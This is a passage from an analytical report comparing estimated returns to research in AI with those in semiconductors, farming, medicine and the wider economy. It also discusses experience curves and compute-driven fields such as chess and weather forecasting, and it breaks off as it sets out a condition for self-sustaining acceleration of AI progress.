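METR's curves have roughly the shape the model predicts, but many other processes with diminishing returns would produce the same shape. A sharper test would restart an agent from a point that another agent had already optimised and check whether its gains collapse. METR's starting point already included some agents' contributions, which may have shortened the measured horizons. Training on the contest would have lengthened the horizons, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether its models had such training. Most importantly, Cunningham and Shetty's model treats progress as the result of thinking alone and leaves out scarce experimental compute.

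### Experiments that could settle the question

The randomised compute budgets that Ho and Whitfill propose could provide a direct estimate of σ, and Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials of their own. The formula shows what such a trial could detect. Suppose some teams receive a tenth of their usual compute, with equal weights on compute and labour:

| σ | Effort with a tenth of the compute | Ceiling with unlimited researchers |
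|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | No gain |
| 0.71 | 24% | 5.7-fold |
| 0.83 | 28% | 32-fold |
| 1 | 32% | No limit |
| 2.58 | 46% | No limit |

A moderately precise trial could distinguish between Whitfill and Wu's two answers. Distinguishing a σ of 0.71 from a σ of 1 would be much harder, although that difference determines whether there is a ceiling. The weight on compute is also unknown, so an effort of 24 per cent would fit a σ of 0.71 with equal weights and a σ of 1 with a weight of 0.62 on compute equally well. To tell these cases apart, the laboratory would need to test at least three budget sizes, and preferably different team sizes as well.

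A short trial would also measure only short-run substitution. Teams that suddenly lose nine tenths of their chips would have no time to develop methods that need less compute, so the trial could find a lower σ than would apply once they had adapted. Davidson's argument about reorganisation concerns the period after teams adapt, so testing it would require keeping the budgets in place for many months.

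Surveying research managers would be quicker. Managers could say how much compute they would give up for one more good researcher, which indicates the weight, and how much slower their team would work with a tenth of its chips, which bears on σ. But their answers would be opinions about research productivity, which are hard to check. METR mentions staff surveys in which people estimated their gains from AI at around twofold and fourfold, both published with warnings against relying on them.

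METR would also like to compare people working with and without AI on the same optimisation problem, since its study measured only agents working alone. It expects people who use AI sensibly to do better than either people or AI alone, but cites an earlier experiment in which AI help made people's performance worse. Companies could contribute without running a trial by publishing their spending on experimental compute over time, as Cunningham and colleagues ask. Researchers would then no longer need the one-third ratio that Whitfill and Wu had to assume.

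## Comparing with research productivity in other fields

Published estimates of r for AI range from about 0.7 to 2, and other fields show whether that is unusual. Most of the evidence comes from Bloom and colleagues, who published their study in final form in 2020. They define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort behind it. With λ set to 1, the law of motion makes this ratio equal to θ·A^(−β). It follows that

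β = (annual fall in research productivity) / (annual growth of A)

and r is 1/β.

### The semiconductor calculation

For chips, A is the number of transistors on a processor. It doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, which is a logarithmic growth rate of 35 per cent a year.

Measuring the effort is harder, because many chip makers also make other things. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, include the whole research budget of a specialist such as Intel in their broad count. For a conglomerate such as IBM, they multiply the research budget by the share of the company's patents that concern semiconductors. They then divide the total by the wages of college graduates.

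By this measure, keeping up the pace took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Effort therefore grew by (ln 18)/43, or 6.7 per cent a year. Since the growth rate of A stayed the same, research productivity fell at that rate too, halving about every ten years. This gives

β = 0.067 / 0.35 = 0.19

r = 1 / 0.19 = 5.2

With this β, each doubling of the transistor count raises the effort needed to keep the count growing at the same rate by about 14 per cent. There were 21 or 22 doublings over 43 years, so these increases compound to the factor of 18.

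The estimate of r depends on how effort and output are measured. A narrower count of effort, which weights each company's budget by its semiconductor patents, rises eightfold and gives an r of 7.2. Bloom and colleagues also measured output as the total factor productivity (TFP) of semiconductor manufacturing. TFP is output relative to a weighted combination of inputs, such as labour and capital. It grew more slowly than the transistor count and gives an r of about 3.

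### Crops, medicine and the whole economy

The same calculation for other fields gives much higher values of β. The last column of the table below assumes that graduates' wages rose one percentage point a year faster than in the official series. Bloom and colleagues made this check because the average graduate may have become less able as more people went to college. The other columns use the official series, so research productivity falls one point a year faster in them than in the last column.

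| Field and period | Output | Growth of output a year | Fall in research productivity a year | β | β with faster wage growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1971–2014 | Transistors per chip | 35% | 6.8% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| US farming, 1970–2007 | TFP | 1.7% | 3.7% | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | 1.4% | 6.2–9.9% | 4.5–7.2 | 3.8–6.4 |
| Soybeans, 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | 1.2% | 4.4–7.3% | 3.8–6.3 | 2.9–5.5 |
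| Wheat, 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | 0.9% | 3.3–6.1% | 3.7–6.8 | 2.6–5.7 |
| US economy, 1930–2015 | TFP | 1.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 | 2.5 |

Where output grew steadily, research effort grew about as fast as research productivity fell. The ranges for crops come from two counts of research, one covering only research on better seeds and the other also including crop protection. Cotton is an exception to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find everywhere, because its research productivity rose by 1.3 per cent a year on one of the two counts.

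The annual fall in research productivity is a poor measure of how difficult a field is. It was faster in chips than in the whole economy, but chips also advanced about 20 times as fast. Each doubling of the transistor count raised the research effort needed by 14 per cent, whereas a doubling of American TFP would raise it 8.6-fold.

For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues measure research effort as investment in intellectual property, again divided by graduates' wages. They conclude that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to maintain its growth rate. Other measures of effort have also risen. The number of researchers in OECD countries, for instance, has grown 3.4-fold since 1981.

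In medicine, Bloom and colleagues use the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approves each year as one measure of output. From 1970 to 2014, drug companies' research effort rose ninefold. Their research productivity fell 11-fold by 2007, then partly recovered, leaving it down fivefold by 2014. Bloom and colleagues report no β for drugs because they measure output as a count, not a growth rate. They also note that the count ignores how important each drug is. For cancer and heart disease, they measure output as the years of life saved by lower death rates, and effort partly by the number of scientific publications on the disease. Research productivity for these diseases fell by factors of between 1.2 and 25.

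### Separating ideas from scale

Bloom and colleagues could study only fields in which the research series matched the output, so they dropped the price of light. Even in the fields they kept, the output series reflects both better ideas and greater use of other inputs. Average corn yields depend on the seeds, the weather and the other inputs farmers use. The number of transistors on a chip can rise because engineers make the circuits finer or the chip larger.

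TFP partly solves this problem by subtracting the contributions of labour and capital, but economists usually infer those contributions from each input's share of costs, not from experiments. Scaling laws make it possible to correct for scale in AI, though imperfectly, and none of the cases Bloom and colleagues study allows this correction.

### The unit of progress

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that the conclusion depends on how one defines an idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea about chips raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014 rather than fallen, because chips were gaining transistors about 1.2 million times as fast in 2014, with 18 times the researchers.

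Bloom and colleagues accept that their unit is a convention, and write that a more accurate title might be "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" This reply works for the law of motion, which concerns proportional growth, but it does not justify loose statements that the world is running out of ideas.

The objection is more serious for medicine, where Bloom and colleagues changed the definition to count years of life gained, because life expectancy tends to rise by a steady number of years rather than a steady percentage. Guzey and colleagues recalculated one medical case in two other ways. They found that research productivity between 1975 and 2006 fell 1.9-fold if ideas raise life expectancy by a percentage, but rose 1.2-fold if each extra year of life requires more ideas than the one before. The medical results therefore should not be ranked with those for chips or corn.

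Guzey and colleagues also point out that crop yields grew roughly linearly, whereas Bloom and colleagues measure crop ideas as percentage gains. Linear growth means a falling percentage growth rate, so part of the measured decline in research productivity comes from that definition, though only a small part for corn. Corn yields rose about 1.7-fold over the period, so linear growth would have lowered the percentage growth rate by the same factor, but research productivity fell 12- to 52-fold.

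### Doubts about the data

Guzey and colleagues show how four adjustments could turn the 18-fold rise in the research effort required for chips into a fall. Counting only semiconductor research lowers the rise to eightfold, as Bloom and colleagues had already found. If half of that research concerned products other than processors, such as solar cells, the rise would be fourfold. If the typical researcher's ability had also slipped from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile, and this made researchers a quarter as productive, the rise would disappear. If ageing companies had also become half as good at turning research into products, ideas would have become twice as easy to find.

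Guzey and colleagues present this as hypothetical, and they also consider it implausible that the required number of researchers stayed constant. Only the first adjustment rests on data about semiconductor research. The last adjustment would not show that research productivity held up, since a company that needs twice the staff for the same advance has become less productive, whatever the reason. The blog Nintil similarly raises the possibility that some companies became worse at research without ideas becoming scarcer, since the chip results depend heavily on including Intel. If these doubts are right, the r for chips, which is already high, would be higher. With a fourfold rise in effort, it would be about 11.

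Another objection is that a single technology may not represent the whole economy. Research on one device may slow down while new devices take over, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and answer it with figures for the whole economy. The point also affects comparisons with AI. The estimates of A for language models cover the move from LSTMs to transformers, which may account for most of the gain at the frontier, while the transistor series covers a single kind of device and so includes no gain from a switch of this kind.

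The figures for the whole economy depend on TFP, which Guzey and colleagues consider a very bad measure of innovation. American TFP fell by about 2 per cent between 1973 and 1982. Over the same years, the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, average crop yields rose by 16 per cent, and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970. TFP also misses much of the value of free services such as Wikipedia.

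A decade of measurement error matters less in a series that covers 85 years, but a lasting error would bias r. To raise the r for the American economy from 0.32 to 1, true TFP growth would have to be about three times the official figure. Errors can also make r too high. Erdil and colleagues note that some growth models attribute part of TFP growth to a better allocation of resources, which leaves less growth to attribute to ideas and lowers r.

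### Less able recruits

Ekerdt and Wu argue that research productivity can fall because a growing research sector attracts less suitable people. Those with the greatest advantage in research over other work become researchers first, so average output per researcher declines as the sector expands. Erdil and colleagues cite this argument as a reason why dividing spending by wages may not be enough, since the latest recruit can be less productive than the average one.

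If the measured number of researchers rises tenfold while their average ability halves, true effort rises only fivefold. The logarithm of effort then grows by 1.61 instead of 2.30, so r should be 43 per cent higher. For the whole American economy, this would raise r from 0.32 to 0.46. Average ability would have to fall by almost four fifths to raise r to 1.

The effect also ends when the share of people in research stops rising, so Ekerdt and Wu consider such declines temporary. This matters for forecasts because a real shortage of ideas would persist even after that share stabilized. AI companies have increased their staff two- to threefold a year, so the same bias could make their r look too low. It would not apply to additional copies of an AI system, because they are all equally able.

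According to Erdil and colleagues, a meta-analysis by Neves and Sequeira (2018) found weakly diminishing returns to a larger stock of ideas, and another by Sequeira and Neves (2020) found fairly strong diminishing returns to greater effort at a given time (crowding). These findings suggest a modest β and a λ well below 1 in the law of motion.

These results can be consistent with those of Bloom and colleagues, who attribute all the diminishing returns to β. An r of 0.32 could come from a λ of 1 and a β of 3.1, or from a λ of 0.3 and a β of about 0.9. But knowing that λ is low and β is modest is not enough to determine r, because r is λ divided by β, and a ratio of two small numbers is very sensitive to errors in either. If λ is 0.3, r is 1 when β is 0.3 and 3 when β is 0.1.

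### Patents and growth

The most substantial revision of the finding is *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), which links American companies' patents to census records from 1977 to 2021. The data reproduce the original puzzle: research spending rose threefold, while the growth of sales per worker changed little. The paper then studies separately how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth.

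Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. Among companies listed on the stock market, which many earlier studies relied on, patents per dollar fell, but citations and breakthrough patents per dollar rose. Listed companies' share of patents fell from 63 to 55 per cent over that period, and manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 to 12 per cent, so studies of manufacturers and listed companies missed a growing share of invention.

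Within a company, one per cent more research spending was associated with 0.26 per cent more patents at the start of the period and 0.48 per cent more at the end. Fort and colleagues caution that these estimates are not causal. Companies with growing numbers of patents also raised their sales per worker, and this relationship didn't weaken over time. Growth from other sources slowed, especially after 2002, possibly because companies benefited less from each other's ideas.

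Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that ideas outside the patent system may matter more for growth and may have become harder to find. Erdil and colleagues warn that changes in patent law can also alter the number of patents without any change in research. When Fort and colleagues allow for changes that affect all companies at once, only 2 of their 18 comparisons show a statistically significant long-run decline in patenting at a given level of research.

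The disagreement with Bloom and colleagues is smaller than the titles suggest, because the two studies use different units. Patents per dollar measures the absolute flow of ideas, while Bloom and colleagues measure proportional growth. If each researcher produced a constant number of patents, which corresponds to a β of 1, the stock of patents would still grow by a smaller percentage each year unless the number of researchers increased. A rising ratio of patents to research input corresponds to a β below 1. If growth is also steady, r is above 1 when patents are the output. When TFP is the output, r is 0.32 for roughly the same economy.

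Fort and colleagues also argue, more generally, that Bloom and colleagues can always match the data by choosing a different β for each industry and period, although the law of motion treats β as a constant. Calculating β for a field therefore doesn't confirm that the law describes it.

### The estimates in one table

The table lists these results alongside those for software and AI. "Compute saved" stands for algorithmic efficiency. The Bayesian estimates have 90 per cent credible intervals, and the Stockfish estimate has a 95 per cent interval.

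| Field and period | Output | Research input | Estimator | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1971–2014 | Transistors per chip | Spending divided by wages | Growth rates | 5.2–7.2 |
| Semiconductor manufacturing, 1975–2011 | TFP | Spending divided by wages | Growth rates | About 3 |
| US farming, 1970–2007 | TFP | Spending divided by wages | Growth rates | 0.45 |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | Spending divided by wages | Growth rates | 0.14–0.22 |
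| US economy, 1930–2015 | TFP | Spending divided by wages | Growth rates | 0.32 |
| US companies, 1977–2017 | Patents | Inflation-adjusted spending | Trend in patents per dollar | Above 1 |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers, 1997–2018 | Compute saved | People publishing | Bayesian | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Compute saved | People publishing | Bayesian | 1.1 (0.3–3.1) |
| Stockfish, 2013–2024 | Compute saved | Tests per day | Maximum likelihood | 0.83 (0.5–1.1) |
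| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Compute saved | People publishing | Bayesian | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Practice saved | People publishing | Bayesian | 1.6 (0.5–3.7) |
| OpenAI, 2022–2025 | Compute saved | Staff and compute, weighted by spending | Growth rates | 0.96 |

The fairest comparison is between computer vision, SAT solvers and linear programming, because their estimates use the same output measure, input measure and method. The estimate for computer vision falls between the other two, and its interval overlaps with both of theirs. The estimate for Stockfish uses the same kind of output but a different measure of effort, and it is somewhat lower. AI research therefore looks ordinary compared with other software, but the comparison is weak because the intervals are wide and the SAT estimate relies on a rough figure for algorithmic progress.

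Comparisons between software and the older industries depend on the unit used to measure each technology. If a technology is measured by B = A^k instead of A, its measured growth is k times as fast for the same research effort, so r is also k times as large. For example, the number of transistors on a chip of fixed size rises with the square of how finely engineers can draw the circuits. The r for chips is 5.2 when measured by transistor count, but would be 2.6 if measured by fineness.

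The same conversion changes AI's position even more. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, a better algorithm lowers reducible loss in proportion to A^(−0.178) at fixed training compute. If output were measured as the inverse of reducible loss instead of compute saved, OpenAI's r would be 0.178 × 0.96, or 0.17, which is within the range for corn. AI research looks several times as productive as corn research only if halving the compute needed for a given loss counts as much progress as doubling a field's yield, and we can't determine from the data whether it should.

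One reason to prefer compute as the unit for AI is that AI systems that do research run on compute. With that unit, an r of 1 is the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Chips had a far higher r without accelerating in this way, because doubling the number of transistors does not double the number of chip engineers. An r of 1 is therefore not a comparable threshold for chips, corn or the whole economy.

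The pace of spending also makes AI hard to compare with other fields. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, so it would take more than 20 years to triple.

At the growth rates Ho and Whitfill used, OpenAI's research effort rose about 31-fold in three years, more than research effort on chips rose in 43 years. If algorithmic efficiency grew steadily over those three years, research productivity by Bloom and colleagues' definition fell by about two thirds a year. That would be by far the steepest fall of any field compared here, but it mostly reflects how fast the inputs grew.

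The series is also too short to allow for much delay between research and results. In their calculation for semiconductor TFP, Bloom and colleagues compare productivity growth with research done five years earlier. A five-year delay would be longer than the entire OpenAI series, and even a one-year delay would matter if effort had recently accelerated. As far as the wide intervals show, AI research is typical of software research, and it cannot yet be distinguished from research in the older industries.

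## Comparing with experience curves and other fields that run on computing

Few industries publish good figures on research effort, so forecasters often relate a technology's cost to how much of it companies have produced instead, or simply to the date. The curve of cost against production looks much like a scaling law on a graph, but it measures something different.

### Wright's law and Moore's law

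In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a constant proportion each time cumulative production doubled. If Z is the number of units ever made and c the cost of one unit, then

c = c₀ · Z^(−ω)

Forecasters call this an experience curve, or Wright's law. The learning rate, 1 − 2^(−ω), is the fraction by which cost falls each time Z doubles.

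Solar panels are the standard example. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* gives a price of $106.09 per watt in 1976, when the world had installed 0.3 megawatts, and $0.377 in 2019, when it had installed 578,553 megawatts. Capacity therefore doubled 20.9 times while the price fell 281-fold. Each doubling multiplied the price by 281^(−1/20.9), or 0.76, so the learning rate was 24 per cent and ω was 0.39. (The article arrives at 19.3 per cent because it uses 0.31, the proportional price rise for each halving of capacity, as the exponent.)

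Installed solar capacity reached 2,844 gigawatts by the end of 2025, according to ITRPV (2026), an annual industry roadmap. At a learning rate of 24 per cent, the price should have fallen to about $0.20 per watt, but it was $0.09. ITRPV attributes the steep fall in 2024 partly to overcapacity. In 2025 the price rose by about 9 per cent after China regulated the market, although the growth in cumulative shipments implied a fall of about 10 per cent. A curve fitted to prices therefore reflects profit margins as well as production costs.

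Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip. In its general form, cost falls by a constant percentage each year, however much the industry produces:

c = c₀ · e^(−μt)

By this law, the price of solar panels fell by about 12 per cent a year between 1976 and 2019.

### Testing the laws on past data

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared six formulas for predicting costs on 62 technologies, from beer to memory chips, with 10 to 39 years of data each. They repeatedly fitted each formula to the early part of a series and used it to forecast the rest. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula based on economies of scale, which used only current annual production, did worse over short horizons. Another, which combined cumulative production with time, fitted past data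 well but forecast so badly that they dropped it.

The square root of the logarithmic error grew by roughly 0.025 for each additional year of the forecast. For example, a forecast based on data up to 2009 put the cost of electricity from household solar panels at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two in either direction. The forecast for 2030 was 2 cents, with an expected error of about a factor of five. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

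Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a version of Moore's law that starts each forecast from the latest known cost. They collected 66 series, kept the 53 in which costs had clearly fallen, and made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only six years of data. If the random shocks in successive years are independent and have a standard deviation of K, the mean squared logarithmic error of a forecast is roughly

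K² · (τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead and m the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ term represents future shocks, which accumulate. The τ²/m term represents the error in the estimated trend, which matters more the further ahead one looks.

For solar panels, K is 0.15. A ten-year forecast based on five yearly changes would typically be wrong by a factor of 2.3, and one based on 33 by a factor of 1.7. Actual errors were larger, because a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, errors grew with the forecast horizon much as predicted, although progress over long horizons was slightly slower than forecast.

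Their own solar forecast started from $0.82 per watt in 2013 and assumed a fall of about 10 per cent a year, which gives $0.25 for 2025. Their formula gives a 95 per cent range of $0.05 to $1.27. ITRPV's price of $0.09 is within that range, even after adjusting for inflation, but the range was wide enough to include a price rise of more than 50 per cent.

The 13 series that Farmer and Lafond left out include crude oil and nuclear power, whose cost rose. They chose the series by looking at the full history, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. The test therefore measures how well trends persist in technologies that turned out to improve. A forecaster who does not know whether a technology will improve should expect larger errors.

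### Why the two laws are hard to tell apart

Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that Wright's law follows automatically if production grows exponentially while cost falls exponentially. If Z grows at a rate g and cost falls at a rate μ, eliminating time from the two equations gives

c ∝ Z^(−μ/g)

so ω equals μ/g. For solar panels, the logarithmic growth rates were 0.131 for the fall in price and 0.337 for capacity, and their ratio is 0.39, as before. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every technology, and that ω closely matched this ratio.

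*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) examines the problem with data on 51 products. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate, the two laws have the same expected forecast error. Wright's law can do better if that growth fluctuates, but adding up production over the years smooths out most fluctuations. The paper's test also gives Wright's law the actual future production, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

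The same difficulty arises with research effort. When it grows steadily, we can estimate only the ratio of λ to β. Costs could fall because workers gain experience, because companies expecting large sales spend more on research, or because of advances elsewhere. Cheaper products also sell better, so falling costs could increase production. Lafond and colleagues cite studies of technologies that improved substantially before companies had produced much, which production experience cannot explain.

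The Second World War provides a better test, because demand for weapons depended on the war, not on their price, and production did not simply grow with time. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, found that production experience and outside technological progress lowered American costs by roughly similar amounts. Our World in Data cites the study as evidence that experience drove prices down, which is only half of the finding. If the same split applied to solar panels, an extra doubling of production would lower their cost by about 13 per cent instead of 24.

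Analysts also have to decide whose production to count, much as they do with researchers in AI. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares solar forecasts based on global deployment with separate forecasts for each country. It rejects one of the country-level models, in which costs would probably diverge between countries.

### Comparing an experience curve with a scaling law

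| | Experience curve | Scaling law |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal axis | All the units ever produced | Parameters, tokens or compute in one training run |
| Vertical axis | Cost or price of one unit | Loss of the trained model |
| Source of data | History of an industry | Controlled experiments |
| Varying inputs separately | Rarely possible, because production, research and factory size grow together | Routine |
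| New ideas | Usually included | Held fixed |
| Lower limit | Usually none in the formula | Irreducible loss, ℓ₀ |

The horizontal axes of experience curves and scaling laws differ more than they seem to. An experience curve tracks cumulative production, so the thousandth aeroplane is cheaper than the first even if the factory has not grown. Training runs do not accumulate in this way, and a developer can train a large model before a small one, whereas an industry can only move along its experience curve in one direction.

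Early experience curves held some ideas fixed. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright studied better ways to manufacture a given design, not new designs. The modern solar curve also includes the effects of better cells, larger factories, cheaper silicon and stronger competition. The curve alone can't show how much 1976 panels would cost if a modern industry made them in today's quantities.

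The law of motion is the part of AI economics that most resembles an experience curve. Suppose that λ is 1, that research effort is proportional to production, and that A has grown far beyond its starting level. Then A^β is proportional to cumulative production, Z. If cost is 1/A, it falls as Z^(−1/β), and ω equals r.

This doesn't make solar's 0.39 an estimate of r, because research may have grown more slowly than production. If research effort had grown at a logarithmic rate of 0.10 a year, for instance, r would be 1.3. Without data on research effort over time, an experience curve can't show how the returns to solar research compare with the returns to AI research.

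### How random search can produce a power law

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, show how an experience curve could arise. Their model simplifies one by Philip Auerswald and colleagues, who had extended John Muth's model of a single component to several. In the simplest case, a manufacturer tries new versions of a single component at random and keeps a version only if it is cheaper. If every cost between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the expected cost after t attempts is

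c = 1/(1 + t)

The expected cost is 0.1 after 9 attempts and 0.01 after 99. Progress slows because, as the current version gets cheaper, the next attempt is less likely to improve on it and saves less when it does.

Real components affect each other. A lighter engine, for example, may need a different mounting. Suppose that changing any component also changes the costs of others, so that d components change together, and the manufacturer keeps the change only if their combined cost falls. After many attempts,

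c ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how rare very cheap versions are, and equals 1 if all costs are equally likely. With γ at 1, doubling the number of attempts halves the cost if d is 1, but lowers it by only 21 per cent if d is 3. McNerney and colleagues give 20 per cent as a typical figure for real products. The total number of components does not affect the exponent. If some components are much harder to improve than others, they eventually account for most of the cost, and progress comes in occasional large steps.

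If research effort is measured in attempts, this is the law of motion with λ equal to 1 and β equal to γd. The model thus offers one reason why ideas get harder to find, and predicts that this happens faster in designs whose parts depend heavily on each other. To test this, McNerney and colleagues suggest comparing engineers' charts of how components interact with each technology's cost history, but γ is hard to measure separately. It is also unclear what counts as an attempt, since analysts could use production, investment, research spending or time. The model also assumes that inventors learn nothing from earlier attempts.

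Power laws also arise without any search for better methods. If a pollster estimates the average height of a population from D randomly chosen people, the expected squared error falls as 1/D. For large samples, this is the same curve as in the single-component model, though the pollster's method never changes. The data term in a scaling law, b/D^δ, likewise describes how much a fixed recipe improves with more text. So a similar exponent in an experience curve is not evidence that AI research and manufacturing improve for the same reason.

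Two unrelated trends can produce a power law too. The number of transistors on a chip grew at a logarithmic rate of about 0.35 a year, so plotting the price of solar panels against it would give an exponent of about 0.37. That is close to the 0.39 from plotting the price against solar capacity, even though adding transistors to a chip does not make solar panels cheaper.

### Five fields that run on computing

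Other fields that have rapidly increased their use of computing are a closer comparison. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected data on performance and computing in five of these fields. For oil, they measured how often BP's exploratory offshore wells succeeded, after removing the downward trend caused by the easier sites running out.

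| Field | Gain from ten times the computing | Computing needed for a given gain | Variation in performance explained by computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 2.6 times for 100 points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 2.5 times for 100 points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, three days ahead | Error 0.33°F smaller | About 1,000 times for 1°F | 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 31 times for 10 points | 87% |
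| Oil exploration | 43 percentage points | 1.7 times for 10 percentage points | 85% |

In every field, each equal step in performance required multiplying computing power by the same factor. Progress was steady because computing power grew exponentially, by between 38 and 145 per cent a year. For example, the American weather agency's computing power grew nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017, while its average error in forecasting temperatures three days ahead fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017.

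The last column measures how closely performance follows a straight line in the logarithm of computing, not how much of the progress computing caused. Better algorithms that arrived along with faster computers improve that fit. Thompson and colleagues accept that their figures include the algorithms needed to use the additional computing. They also cite a study according to which a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have matched the world champion Garry Kasparov. IBM needed a supercomputer to do that a few years later. A software gain that large is hard to reconcile with attributing only 12 per cent of the variation in chess performance to factors other than computing.

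In Go, computing could account for most of the improvement in programs, even though it explains only half of the variation between them. Computing grew by 95 per cent a year after 1990, which at 246 Elo points per tenfold increase would add about 71 points a year. Programs have gained 84 points a year on average since the 1970s.

Two of the estimates use very little data. Of about 200 papers on protein folding, only five gave enough detail to estimate how much computing they used, and those five include two generations of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. For oil, the study was meant to cover four companies but could use data from only one, BP. At a given level of computing, BP's success rate appears to fall by 14 percentage points a year, which would add up to an impossible 140 points in a decade. The analysis probably fails to separate the growth of computing from the exhaustion of easy sites,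 because both continued steadily over the same years.

Thompson and colleagues argue that more computing causes better performance, citing tests that engineers in these fields run. The weather agency, for example, can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours to see whether a computer twice as fast would improve the forecast. Such a test is much like a scaling experiment, since it changes the amount of computing and keeps the method fixed. But the study reports historical trends, not the results of these tests, so its slopes combine the effects of better methods and more computing, as does the slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index across all models.

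The study also estimates elasticities of performance with respect to computing, which range from 0.02 to 0.11. Their similarity to the exponents of scaling laws depends on the units used for performance. An Elo rating is already logarithmic, with 400 points corresponding to a tenfold change in the odds of winning. Measured by those odds, the elasticity in chess is about 0.6 instead of 0.05. The number of Elo points gained per tenfold increase in computing also affects estimates of research productivity. Erdil and colleagues counted 99 Elo points as a doubling of Stockfish's efficiency, but 242 points per tenfold increase implies 73 points per doubling, which would raise their r from 0.83 to about 1.1.

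### Engineering rules and the claim that AI is special

Engineers have long planned with rules similar to a production function for single training runs. IBM's team expected its chess computer Deep Blue to gain 200 Elo points for each tenfold increase in speed, and used this estimate to decide how much hardware it needed to beat Kasparov. Weather forecasters know that doubling a model's resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times the computing. By that rule, the European forecasting centre's move from a 210-kilometre grid in 1979 to a 9-kilometre grid in 2016 took almost 13,000 times the computing. The rule gives the computing needed for a finer grid but not how much better the forecasts will be, just as 6ND gives the compute for a training run but not its loss.

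Chemical engineers often assume that the cost of a plant rises with its capacity to the power of 0.6. Doubling capacity then raises the total cost by 52 per cent, so the cost per tonne of capacity falls by 24 per cent. The learning rate for solar panels is also 24 per cent, but much of the saving in chemical plants comes from geometry, because a tank's volume grows faster than the area of its walls. The rule lets a company estimate the cost of a large plant from that of a small one. It fails when the equipment reaches the largest size that manufacturers can build or transport, because the company must then buy several units instead of a larger one.

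A wind turbine's power is proportional to the area its blades sweep, so doubling the rotor's diameter quadruples the power at a given wind speed. But doubling every dimension of a blade would make it eight times as heavy, so engineers had to find lighter designs to keep building larger turbines. The power rule was therefore not enough on its own to predict cost.

In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the effect of reducing all of a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor. A factor of 1.4 would fit twice as many transistors into the same area and make them about 40 per cent faster, without using more power. Chip makers relied on this for three decades. This scaling stopped working in the mid-2000s because lower voltages would have let too much current leak through transistors that were switched off. Transistor counts kept rising but processor speeds almost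 stopped improving, so a forecaster who used the count as a measure of speed would have missed the change.

AI is therefore like some other fields in having measured laws that relate inputs to outputs, and in letting engineers vary the inputs one at a time. Engineers in other fields can also express a better design as an equivalent amount of input. For example, a new blade shape that raises the share of the wind's energy a turbine captures from 40 to 44 per cent adds as much power as making the rotor's diameter 5 per cent larger.

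The difference is that gains in turbine efficiency have a known limit, while gains in AI training efficiency do not. No turbine of this kind can capture more than about 59 per cent of the wind's energy, so a design that already captures 40 per cent can improve by at most a factor of 1.5. The compute needed to match GPT-2's loss has fallen 700-fold, and nobody has established how much further it can fall. Engineers can derive the turbine's limit from physics before they build anything. AI developers have no comparable way to calculate where their curve will stop, even if they measure it in great detail, because the exponents of scaling laws come from fits to finished training runs.

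## Using the estimates to forecast AI progress

A forecast of AI progress needs both the training function, which scaling experiments measure, and the research production function, which analysts must infer from history. Cunningham and colleagues combine the two in a condition for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems alone would keep speeding up progress in AI capabilities even if human staff, compute and other outside inputs stopped growing.

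### The condition

Suppose a laboratory's staff and computers are fixed and its algorithmic efficiency, A, rises by one per cent. This makes its next model v per cent more capable. The laboratory uses its models for research, and each one per cent of extra capability raises research effort by u per cent, so effort rises by u × v per cent. By the law of motion, the extra effort makes progress faster by λ × u × v per cent. But the advance in A also makes further ideas harder to find, which slows progress by β per cent. Progress speeds up if the first effect is larger, and dividing both by β gives

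r × u × v > 1

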